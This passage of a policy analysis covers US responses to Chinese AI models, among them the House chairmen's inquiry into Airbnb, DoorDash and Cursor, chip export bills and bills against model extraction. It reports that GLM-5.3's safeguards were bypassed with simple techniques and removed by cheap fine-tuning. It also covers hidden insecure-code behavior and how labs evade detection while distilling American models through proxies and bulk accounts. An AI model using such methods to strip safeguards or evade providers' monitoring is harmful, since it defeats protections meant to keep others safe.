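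Supporters can reply that Beijing has legal power over Chinese developers that it does not have over American ones, and that a model's origin is much easier to check than its behavior. A small agency cannot audit every model, so a rule it can apply quickly is useful even if it is sometimes wrong. This reply is convincing for chatbots and other online services. It is weaker for open-weight models, because their origin is often hard to trace and the government can test them as much as it likes.

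The security assessments that the USCC proposed in 2026 offer a way to combine the two. The government would select models for extra scrutiny based on their origin, then allow or bar them based on the assessment. The assessment could still miss a well-hidden backdoor. That risk is a good reason to keep an outright ban for weapons or intelligence systems, where one failure could be disastrous, but a weak reason to keep one for a program that sorts public comments on a farm regulation.

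### Stale lists and dependence

Any list of AI models also goes out of date quickly. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, an updated version in May and V3.1 in August. A council that updated its list every 180 days, the slowest pace the No Adversarial AI Act allows, could leave out a new model for most of that model's useful life. The council could update more often, or it could list developers instead of models. Section 1532 already does this for DeepSeek by covering whatever the company develops next. Listing developers would not help with a model that someone else had altered and renamed, which is the problem the bill of materials is supposed to solve.

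The chairmen's main argument in November was the risk of becoming dependent on Chinese AI. They compared it to equipment from the Chinese telecom companies Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned about both companies in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen also cited the Chinese drone maker DJI. Federal agencies and police departments had widely adopted its products by the time the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025.

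These examples support acting early, before agencies have built systems around a Chinese model. But changing course would be easier than the comparison suggests. The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee chairmen wrote that replacing models and their derivatives "can take months of work," much less than the years they cited for Huawei's equipment. Beijing also cannot switch off a model that an agency has already downloaded, though the agency might stop getting updates.

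A ban on government use would do little to reduce dependence in the rest of the economy unless it also covered contractors, as the chairmen want. Covering contractors would make the ban far more expensive, because many of them sell the same software to the government and to everyone else. On December 2 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they lower the cost of AI across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The group represents companies that benefit from cheap models, but the savings are real, and Congress would have to weigh them against the security gains for each kind of contract it wanted to cover.

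## Chinese open-weight models in American companies

On November 20, 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the House Homeland Security Committee, published "Beijing's AI Playbook." The chairmen want Chinese models out of federal contract work, but most of their report is about private companies. They argue that American businesses are coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models, and that these models may behave in ways their users cannot see. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation that any of the companies had broken the law.

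### How the chairmen chose and questioned three companies

In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. The chairmen cited this remark when they opened their investigation in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). They wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and added the food delivery company DoorDash on July 31. Earlier in July, DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang had posted that the company's internal code review worked better with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 than with American models alone, according to a Chinese news article, 观察者网's *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026).

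At least two of the three companies had therefore drawn attention by praising Chinese models in public. The chairmen call the three "illustrative, not exhaustive." A sample like this can show how companies use the models, but it can't be used to estimate how many companies use them.

The chairmen gave DoorDash two weeks to list every Chinese model it used and every security test it had run on them. All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee also received classified briefings and met privately with agencies and researchers. They consulted American AI developers too, some of which compete with the models under investigation. Outsiders cannot judge the part of the evidence that is in a classified annex.

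### What the companies run

Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customized versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run, a small sum for a business of its size. Anysphere sold Cursor's flagship model, Composer 2, under its own name. The public learned that Composer 2 contained a Moonshot model only when an independent developer identified it.

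Airbnb and DoorDash had no contracts with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, so spending figures would not show how much the two companies use the models. This supports the chairmen's first finding, that Chinese open-weight models are widely used but hard to track.

Their main statistic is Chinese models' 41% share of downloads from the leading open-model repository over a year. But downloads don't measure use, since an engineer can download a model several times and never deploy it. Reuters adds in *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, carried by The Jerusalem Post, that the three most popular models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. That ranking leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

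The second finding is that Chinese models appeal to companies because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best closed models. The highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in the independent ranking that the chairmen consulted, behind six Chinese models. The chairmen had acknowledged much of this in July, when they told DoorDash they recognized why companies chose the models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

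### Dependence and hidden behavior

The Select Committee's 2025 report on DeepSeek began with the risk of data flowing to China. In 2026 the two committees accepted that running a model in the United States substantially reduces that risk. In Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, goes further and argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. She is right about data, but a model keeps what it learned in training wherever it runs, and a company can depend on a supplier that never sees its data.

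Chairmen Moolenaar and Garbarino argue that low prices could make American companies dependent on Chinese models. They say Chinese developers sell at a loss, with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. Once customers have built products around the models, the developers could raise their prices, or Beijing could withhold newer versions. The chairmen think this has begun, because some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

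As evidence of intent, they quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described the approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding." This shows that some people in the Chinese system think about open models this way. But a company with few foreign customers also has an ordinary commercial reason to give its model away.

DoorDash told the investigators that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months by its estimate, but that it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. Suddenly losing access to new Chinese models would be inconvenient for DoorDash, but it could probably manage because it would keep the models it had already downloaded.

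The chairmen also worry about behavior that ordinary testing misses. They cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive subject. Tests on routine coding tasks would not reveal this. The effect may be unintended, because training a model to avoid certain subjects could also disrupt its other work when those subjects come up. It matters more for Cursor, whose customers put the code into their own products, than for Airbnb, which uses a model to summarize complaints. Critics also fear deliberate backdoors, but 观察者网 notes that there is no evidence so far that these are widespread.

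The committees also found a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required DeepSeek's technology, and a separate military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. They noted that large American companies use some of the same model families. The tender and the project are weak evidence against the developers, since anyone, including a military, can download an open-weight model, but they do show that the Chinese military finds the models useful.

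### How far the Huawei comparison holds

Moolenaar and Garbarino present all this as a repeat of Huawei. According to Lawfare, seven senators had already cited the program to remove Huawei's equipment when they urged the Commerce Department to scrutinize Chinese models. Lawfare said the comparison was already shaping policy, but questioned whether Washington was drawing the right lessons from it.

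The economics of Chinese open models resemble those of Huawei's equipment, which saved small telephone companies money while the risk to national security fell on everyone. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost." He also argued that Beijing uses state money to drive competitors out of business. If that happens with open models, a company that wants to leave its Chinese supplier may have no cheap alternative, even if switching models is easy.

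But a telephone network needs spare parts, maintenance and software updates, so its operator keeps dealing with the manufacturer, whereas model weights are a file. Chinese law may give Beijing power over Alibaba, but Alibaba can't reach a copy on Airbnb's servers unless Airbnb gives it access. Any harmful behavior would have to be in the weights already when Airbnb downloaded them.

Removing a Chinese model is also much cheaper than removing telecom equipment from towers, since a company can usually run a different model on the same chips. It still has to pay for testing, customizing the new model and rewriting some of the software around it.

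The models are worse than Huawei's equipment in that they are harder to identify. Telephone companies knew whose radios were on their towers, but Cursor's customers had no easy way to know whose model Composer 2 was built on. This supports an inventory more than a ban, because a company can replace a model fairly quickly once it knows the model is there.

### Zhipu's model and the spread of hacking skills

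The most alarming part of the report concerns GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what others can export to it. In August, Zhipu warned that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards because GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu's model page, *GLM-5.3*, says this ability had grown faster than expected as the company expanded the training that follows the main training run.

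*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, thought Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly give safety as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. It also lists the model's safeguards: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks.

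Anyone who runs the weights on their own machines can leave out the screening and the monitoring. The trained refusals come with the weights, but further training can remove most of them. The chairmen cite an estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Many attackers would not need to pay for that training. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis published by Anthropic.

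Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model of its own that it had released only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers distrust open ones, but CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber tasks, and two other testers found it unusually capable:

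- The security company Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).
- Japan's AI Safety Institute rated its ability to develop attack code at more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

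Moolenaar and Garbarino conclude that, in cybersecurity, Chinese models no longer "remain safely six months behind" American ones. But the gap has barely narrowed. The chairmen compared GLM-5.3 with a five-month-old model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, Barry rated it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

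They have better reason to doubt that a six-month lead is safe. Once a model can build complete attacks, that lead gives defenders only a limited time to prepare. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived, but those vulnerabilities still had to be fixed.

A criminal anywhere can also download the weights and attack a target in another country. The chairmen cite South Korea, where an attacker breached several of the largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made tool for testing network security that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American rule about which models Airbnb may use would not have prevented the attack.

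Chinese banks and companies are exposed to cyber threats too. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* suggests that such threats to China's interests could eventually push Beijing toward restricting releases, though they had not yet done so. If Beijing restricted releases, attackers would have fewer new models to download, but American companies waiting for the next version of Qwen would face the cutoff that the chairmen fear.

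Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, replied on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the worst predictions, but investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used, and a month is a short time to plan, carry out and trace a serious attack.

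### Who would have to comply

The chairmen sorted their 12 recommendations into five groups: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing threat information and strengthening defenses, punishing the extraction of American models' capabilities, and setting lasting rules with allies. The recommendations have no legal force. The table shows whom the main ones would affect if Congress or the administration adopted them.

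| Proposal | Who would be affected |
|---|---|
| Bar Chinese models from federal systems | Federal agencies |
| Bar them from federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process | Contractors |
| Bar them from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure | Infrastructure operators, including private ones |
| Create a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials | Companies that sell AI products, if the rules are mandatory or buyers insist |
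| Scrutinize sales of labeled training data to Chinese labs | American data-labeling companies |
| Evaluate Chinese models systematically | Government testers |
| Build American open-weight models | Developers that want government support |

None of these measures would stop Airbnb from using Qwen to answer its guests. A federal contractor whose programmers used Composer 2 on contract work would need to switch tools or get a waiver. The data-labeling proposal could also affect companies that never use a Chinese model. The chairmen cite a Forbes report that American companies earn about $500 million a year from such sales, but do not present the figure as confirmed.

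The rule for infrastructure would affect private companies the most, and its effect would depend on the meaning of "high-risk." The US government includes hotels, restaurants and banks in its critical infrastructure sectors. The rule would affect few companies if "high-risk" meant systems like the controls of a power grid, but it might apply to Airbnb if the term covered any system holding customers' payment details.

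Reuters reported two days before the chairmen's release that the Trump administration was considering a broader but milder measure, which would require American companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models. The requirement would cover Airbnb and DoorDash. It could embarrass some companies into switching, without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It would work only for companies that know whether the products they buy contain Chinese models.

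### Paying for an American alternative

If companies choose Chinese models for their price and quality, an American model that was also cheap and good would reduce the problem without a ban. Moolenaar and Garbarino asked Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources. They also want agencies to use the resulting models because they think this would make private companies more confident in them. The open-source bill that The Star described has a similar aim.

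The United States already has open models to promote, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Inkling from the start-up Thinking Machines. But it is difficult to make money from them, because training is expensive and anyone can run a model with public weights without paying its developer. Nvidia can justify the expense because people who run open models buy chips. Federal computing would lower a start-up's costs, but a start-up with nothing else to sell would still need another source of income.

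Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a post quoted in KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier* that American labs face many restrictions on training data that foreign labs do not. He asked for policies that would reduce this "friction." Congress would have to weigh that request against the interests of the people whose data the labs would use.

The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the warning about GLM-5.3. An American open-weight model good enough to win customers back from Zhipu might be just as good at hacking, and an attacker could remove its safeguards in the same way. The government could test such models before release and ask developers to hold back the most dangerous abilities, but developers may not be able to make a model excellent at programming without also making it good at finding flaws in programs.

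### Replies from business, China and the Democrats

None of the three companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment on the report. When the chairmen wrote to DoorDash in July, a spokesperson said the company supported American leadership in AI and wanted the technology to benefit the wider economy, not just the largest companies.

Open-model advocates make a similar argument about competition. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* describes a July letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others urging policymakers to preserve access to downloadable models. Nearly 200 start-ups also opposed broad restrictions, which they said would raise their costs and strengthen the companies that sell closed models.

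Nvidia has an obvious interest in opposing a blanket ban, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed one, even though it would remove some of his company's cheapest competitors. He preferred controls based on what a model can do and how people might misuse it. These objections are stronger against a general ban than against the chairmen's narrower proposals.

Chinese commentators took the inquiry as a sign of American anxiety. Experts quoted in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), a story in the state-run Global Times, called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The start-ups make the same point about costs, and the chairmen's own finding about price supports it.

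Moolenaar released the DeepSeek report with a Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, but the foreword to this report is by two Republicans. Neither Smalley nor Reuters quoted a Democratic response. Democrats have cosponsored bans on Chinese AI in government, so their absence here does not show that they oppose the recommendations. Their views will matter more from January, when a Democrat takes over the Homeland Security Committee, which, unlike the Select Committee, can approve bills.

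## Withholding chips and model outputs from China

Bans on Chinese models limit what Americans use but do little to stop Chinese companies from building better models. Members of Congress who favor denial want to prevent or at least slow that progress by withholding the American inputs that help Chinese developers catch up. They have concentrated on advanced AI chips, the machines that make them, and the outputs of American models.

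Congress has made more progress on withholding chips than on withholding model outputs. By early December 2026, its leaders had agreed to put three bills on chip exports into the annual defense bill. Its main bill against copying American models had cleared a House committee in April.

### The chip bills

The Commerce Department has set the limits on AI chips by regulation, which it can change without asking Congress. Several bills from 2025 and 2026 would write limits into law.

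| Bill | Main requirement | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Chipmakers must serve American customers before selling advanced AI chips to China | Passed the Senate in 2025, but missing from the final fiscal 2026 NDAA |
| Remote Access Security Act | Commerce could control the renting of restricted chips over the internet | Passed the House in January 2026; the fiscal 2027 NDAA deal has language on the same problem |
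| AI OVERWATCH Act | No sales of the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, and conditions on weaker ones | In the fiscal 2027 NDAA deal |
| Chip Security Act | Commerce must require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips abroad | In the fiscal 2027 NDAA deal |
| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines, including Dutch and Japanese ones | In the fiscal 2027 NDAA deal |

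Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act. The White House reportedly opposed it after protests from Nvidia, according to The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025). But Banks' office wrote in a press release, carried in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), that the administration had put the bill's core principles into the January 2026 rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 chips.

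The Remote Access Security Act deals with a gap in export law, which Congress wrote for items that cross borders. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center imports nothing, so the Commerce Department has had a weaker legal basis for stopping it.

By July, the three other bills were heading for the Senate's defense bill. They needed approval from one last lawmaker, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Scott first signaled support on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

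*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the terms of the deal. It would bar Nvidia from selling Blackwell-class chips, one generation ahead of the H200, to China for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. An earlier version would have stopped companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened this to require US permission.

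Negotiators had not released the final text by December 4, so the terms could still change. The terms have a good chance of becoming law, because Trump would have to veto the whole defense bill to stop them. He vetoed a defense bill in December 2020 over other issues, and Congress overrode him.

### Where Congress is stricter than Trump

Banks presents the AI OVERWATCH Act as support for the president because it "codifies" limits the administration already has. That is mostly accurate for Blackwell chips, but under the act Trump could not lift the limits for 18 months, even if Xi Jinping offered something in return.

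The act would not ban the H200 sales that Trump has allowed, but Commerce would have to approve each export separately instead of issuing blanket permissions. According to Banks' office, it would first have to certify to Congress that the exports would not:

- reduce the supply of chips to American customers or use up factory capacity abroad
- violate existing rules on who may use the chips and for what
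- help unauthorized people use them remotely.

The 30-day window is probably a weaker constraint than it looks. Congress has a similar chance to stop arms sales, but it has never blocked one this way because the president can veto the resolution. The certification may matter more, since an official who signs a false one has to answer for it at a hearing.

The administration has also moved toward Congress's position. In November 2026 Commerce issued a rule that stops Chinese developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2 research note, calls it the department's biggest technology control move of Trump's second term. The rule also requires licenses for five countries with a high risk of smuggling and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. It overlaps with the remote access language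 in the defense bill, but a statute would be harder to challenge in court and harder for the next commerce secretary to reverse.

Many members no longer trust Commerce with this much discretion. Hendrix and Jackson quote John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who said in November that officials appeared to have "knowingly allowed" failures in enforcing export controls. At the Senate Banking Committee's December 3 hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Democrat Elizabeth Warren backed all three bills, saying, "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips to China." She also wanted chips to carry tags showing which country they had gone to. Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and now claimed to support it.

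Industry groups would rather leave the details to Commerce. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026), a lobbyist for 80 technology companies told the same committee in June that Congress should not set limits in statute for years and try to anticipate future inventions. This is a reasonable worry about a permanent limit, because a chip that is advanced today will be ordinary in a few years, but it is a weaker objection to an 18-month ban.

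Flynn also opposed the Chip Security Act because foreign customers might see compulsory tracking as American government control over their computers. He pointed out that the European Union was already worried about a US "kill switch." But on November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for US government audits. If customers accept that, a similar legal requirement is less likely to drive them away.

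### How a rival harvests answers

Suppose a Chinese lab wants its own model to write better code. It sends a large set of programming problems to an American model and asks for the reasoning as well as the solutions. It then tests the solutions, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest.

It is hard to send so many questions without the American company noticing. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory to industry issued in September by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, describes how Chinese companies do it. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. They also send questions through cloud providers and through resellers whose systems automatically hide who is asking.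 To get around the ban on customers connecting from China, they use gray-market proxies known as "transfer stations."

No single provider sees the whole campaign. If an American company blocks one route, the Chinese lab's software switches to another. The lab also checks the quality of the answers, in case the company has noticed and started to sabotage them.

The agencies named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They wrote that these companies had taken billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They accused DeepSeek of using the answers to train R1, which DeepSeek has denied. They thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a milder accusation than saying it directed them.

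The advisory recommends defenses but imposes no penalties. It still matters to Congress because the earlier public evidence came mainly from American companies that compete with the accused.

### Bills against model extraction

The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that the main US laws against computer fraud and trade secret theft are probably not enough to deal with large, state-linked campaigns to copy American models through their outputs. Chinese labs have often paid for access, and the American companies gave them the answers.

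Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the House on April 15. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*.

As introduced, the bill would give the State Department 180 days to determine which foreign companies had extracted capabilities from closed American models and who had sold them fraudulent accounts. The department would publish the extractors' names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List." Within 210 days, Commerce would report to Congress and publish advice on detecting such attacks. The president could then freeze the listed companies' assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them.

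An interagency committee would also have to vote on adding attackers to the Entity List. The introduced text requires this vote only for attacks identified after the first assessment, so the campaigns that prompted the bill would not trigger it. Commerce could still list those companies under its existing powers. But listing may not deter them much. Z.ai, which has been on the list since January 2025, is one of the six companies the agencies accused.

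The bill defines an attack broadly. A foreign company can commit one by using fake accounts, getting around technical barriers, or training a model on another model's answers when the terms of service forbid it. OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore change what counts as a threat to national security by editing its terms of service. The bill also covers attackers from any foreign country, so the president could in theory sanction a French start-up for the same conduct. The Center for Data Innovation supports action against large-scale theft but wants Congress to narrow the bill so that it does not discourage legitimate research.

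Sanctions could also hurt American companies. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* warns that blocking a Chinese lab's property would raise hard questions for businesses that have built products on its open-weight models. If the president sanctioned Alibaba, for example, Airbnb would need to find out whether it could keep using Qwen.

In October, Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides sponsored a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, points out that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack to exclude the ordinary sharing open models depend on. Johnson also notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists and media organizations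 for training on their work without permission.

The White House has been closer to Congress on distillation than on chips. In an April memo, it promised to share information with American AI companies and to "explore a range of measures" against foreign distillers. The companies also need to share information with each other, since each sees only part of a distillation campaign. Just Security reports that uncertainty over antitrust law discourages them from doing so, and that the Huizenga bill, as it stood in April, did not address this.

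Just Security expected that members might attach the Huizenga bill to the defense bill, but the deal Faisal describes includes only the three chip bills. Both extraction bills will expire unless Congress acts before January 3, 2027.

### The ENFORCE Act of 2024

An earlier bill, the ENFORCE Act, was meant to control AI models themselves. Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced it in May 2024 with Republican Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Democrat Susan Wild. McCaul said the government had clear tools for keeping important hardware from foreign militaries but not for "the AI systems themselves."

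The bill would have let the Commerce Department restrict exports of future AI systems that threaten national security. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill*, it would not have covered existing systems or advanced ones that pose no such threat. The committee approved the bill that month, but it expired when that Congress ended.

The Biden administration concluded that it already had some power to restrict model exports. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, just before companies had to comply, so it remains open to dispute whether Commerce can restrict models without a new law.

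Controls on weights might stop a company from moving a model to a data center in China, but they would not stop a Chinese lab from querying a model hosted in the United States and distilling it. If the controls covered open weights, they could also prevent American developers from publishing the kind of model that Moolenaar now wants the government to promote.

### How much China needs the chips and the answers

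Withholding chips and model outputs from China makes sense only if China depends on them, the controls keep it from getting most of them, and the benefits of the resulting delay outweigh the drawbacks.

China depends on American chips, but it is uncertain for how long. Rhodium Group estimated how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies could rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, the US government would shut down smuggling and remote access and withdraw the H200 licenses. The table gives its estimates for 2030.

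| US policy | If China struggles to make its own chips | If China succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 17 times | 5 times |

The stricter policy is better for the United States in both cases, but its benefit depends heavily on whether Chinese factories succeed. If they do, the United States ends up no further ahead under strict controls than it would under loose controls with the factories failing. This is a good argument for the MATCH Act, because equipment controls are meant to keep the factories from succeeding. Flynn, who opposed chip tracking, told senators that China was using machines from allied countries to make AI chips and to work toward more advanced chipmaking machines of its own. He wanted equipment controls that the allies would adopt too.

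Chinese developers' dependence on answers from American models is harder to measure. The three agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, more cautiously called it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security. Developers use distilled answers mostly in the later stages of training, where a small set of good examples can make a large difference. Billions of tokens could therefore matter, even though DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. This fits Nathan Lambert's view that distillation can save a lab time in areas where it is behind.

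Harrigan told Johnson that China may be trailing by choice, staying six to 12 months behind and copying American models for 5% to 10% of the cost until the American market falters and China can overtake it. If he is right, a lack of chips is not what is holding China back. But a country content to follow would have little reason to smuggle chips, and Chinese buyers evidently think it is worth the trouble.

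### Whether the controls work

Smuggling is also the clearest evidence that the controls can be evaded. Huang acknowledged at the December hearing that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In November, Commerce added seven Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Until that month's new rule, Chinese developers could often rent chips overseas instead of smuggling them. Rhodium thinks any coherent policy, including the looser one, requires closing these routes.

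Still, leaky controls can slow a country down, because smuggled chips cost more, arrive unpredictably and come without normal support from the manufacturer. Rhodium estimates that the United States will have about six or seven times China's computing power in 2027, even without stricter enforcement.

That advantage hasn't produced an equally large lead in models. CAISI measured a gap of only eight months for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Efficient design explains some of this, and distillation may explain more. FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for a hard line on China, calls distillation a loophole in the chip controls because a lab that copies capabilities needs less computing power to develop them. If so, Congress is restricting China's access to chips while leaving distillation largely unrestricted.

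Enforcement also costs money. Flynn wanted Congress to approve a $215 million budget increase, about 90%, for the Commerce bureau that runs export controls. That might do as much to keep controlled technology from China as another bill would, since the bureau already has more rules than it can easily enforce.

### What a delay is worth

Whitesides gave the safety argument for denying China access when he introduced his bill with Harrigan. He said every month that the United States keeps China from stealing its progress is a month "to build the safeguards this technology needs." According to Rhodium, Anthropic makes a stronger version of this argument. The company thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors, and that this is dangerous enough to justify limiting how fast American labs advance. But it thinks the United States can accept such limits only if it also slows China.

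A delay of a few months would matter most if AI began to improve itself quickly, since developers could use the time to make the process safer. If progress stays gradual, China will reach the same point a little later and the delay will have achieved much less.

Whitesides' argument also depends on what Americans do with the time. As their sponsors and the press describe them, none of the three chip bills would require developers to spend it on safety. The AI OVERWATCH Act would instead direct the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" for winning the race. The argument therefore depends on a second policy, which Congress has not passed.

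Huang and others who oppose tighter controls argue that such controls push China to make its own chips and give up the chance to keep it dependent on American ones. This argument is weaker now that Beijing is unwilling to stay dependent. Rhodium finds that China is already trying to do without American chips, and expects it to continue even if Washington wavers between tighter and looser controls. Looser controls might slow that effort, but they probably would not end it.

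The financial cost to Nvidia is smaller than it once was. The company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, has more to lose, since it expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. The United States would therefore be asking ASML to bear much of the cost of its own policy.

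### Leverage or lost trust

Some supporters of withholding chips and model outputs think it would help the United States negotiate with China. Just Security makes this case for the Huizenga bill, under which the president "may" impose sanctions but doesn't have to. American negotiators could offer to hold off on sanctions if Chinese labs stopped their campaigns, gave up their fraudulent accounts and let someone verify that they had. They couldn't make that offer if sanctions were automatic.

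The same reasoning counts against part of the AI OVERWATCH Act, because a president who cannot lift the Blackwell ban for 18 months cannot trade it for an agreement on AI safety. Supporters of the ban may consider this an advantage, since they fear that Trump would trade it for something else. The United States has already used chip controls as leverage for something other than AI safety. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China as part of a deal over rare-earth magnets.

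Opponents argue that withholding chips and model outputs ruins the trust that talks require. Chinese officials have reason to suspect that American warnings about AI risk are an excuse for holding China back, particularly when an American company argues for slowing both countries but would use export controls to slow China. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, told Washington to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies." Liu did not threaten to end talks on AI.

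Chip controls have not so far led China to break off talks with the United States. The two countries held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after two rounds of chip restrictions, and Xi met Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, days after the Commerce Department issued its toughest rule in years. China has broken off talks over other disputes, as in July 2024, when it suspended discussions on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

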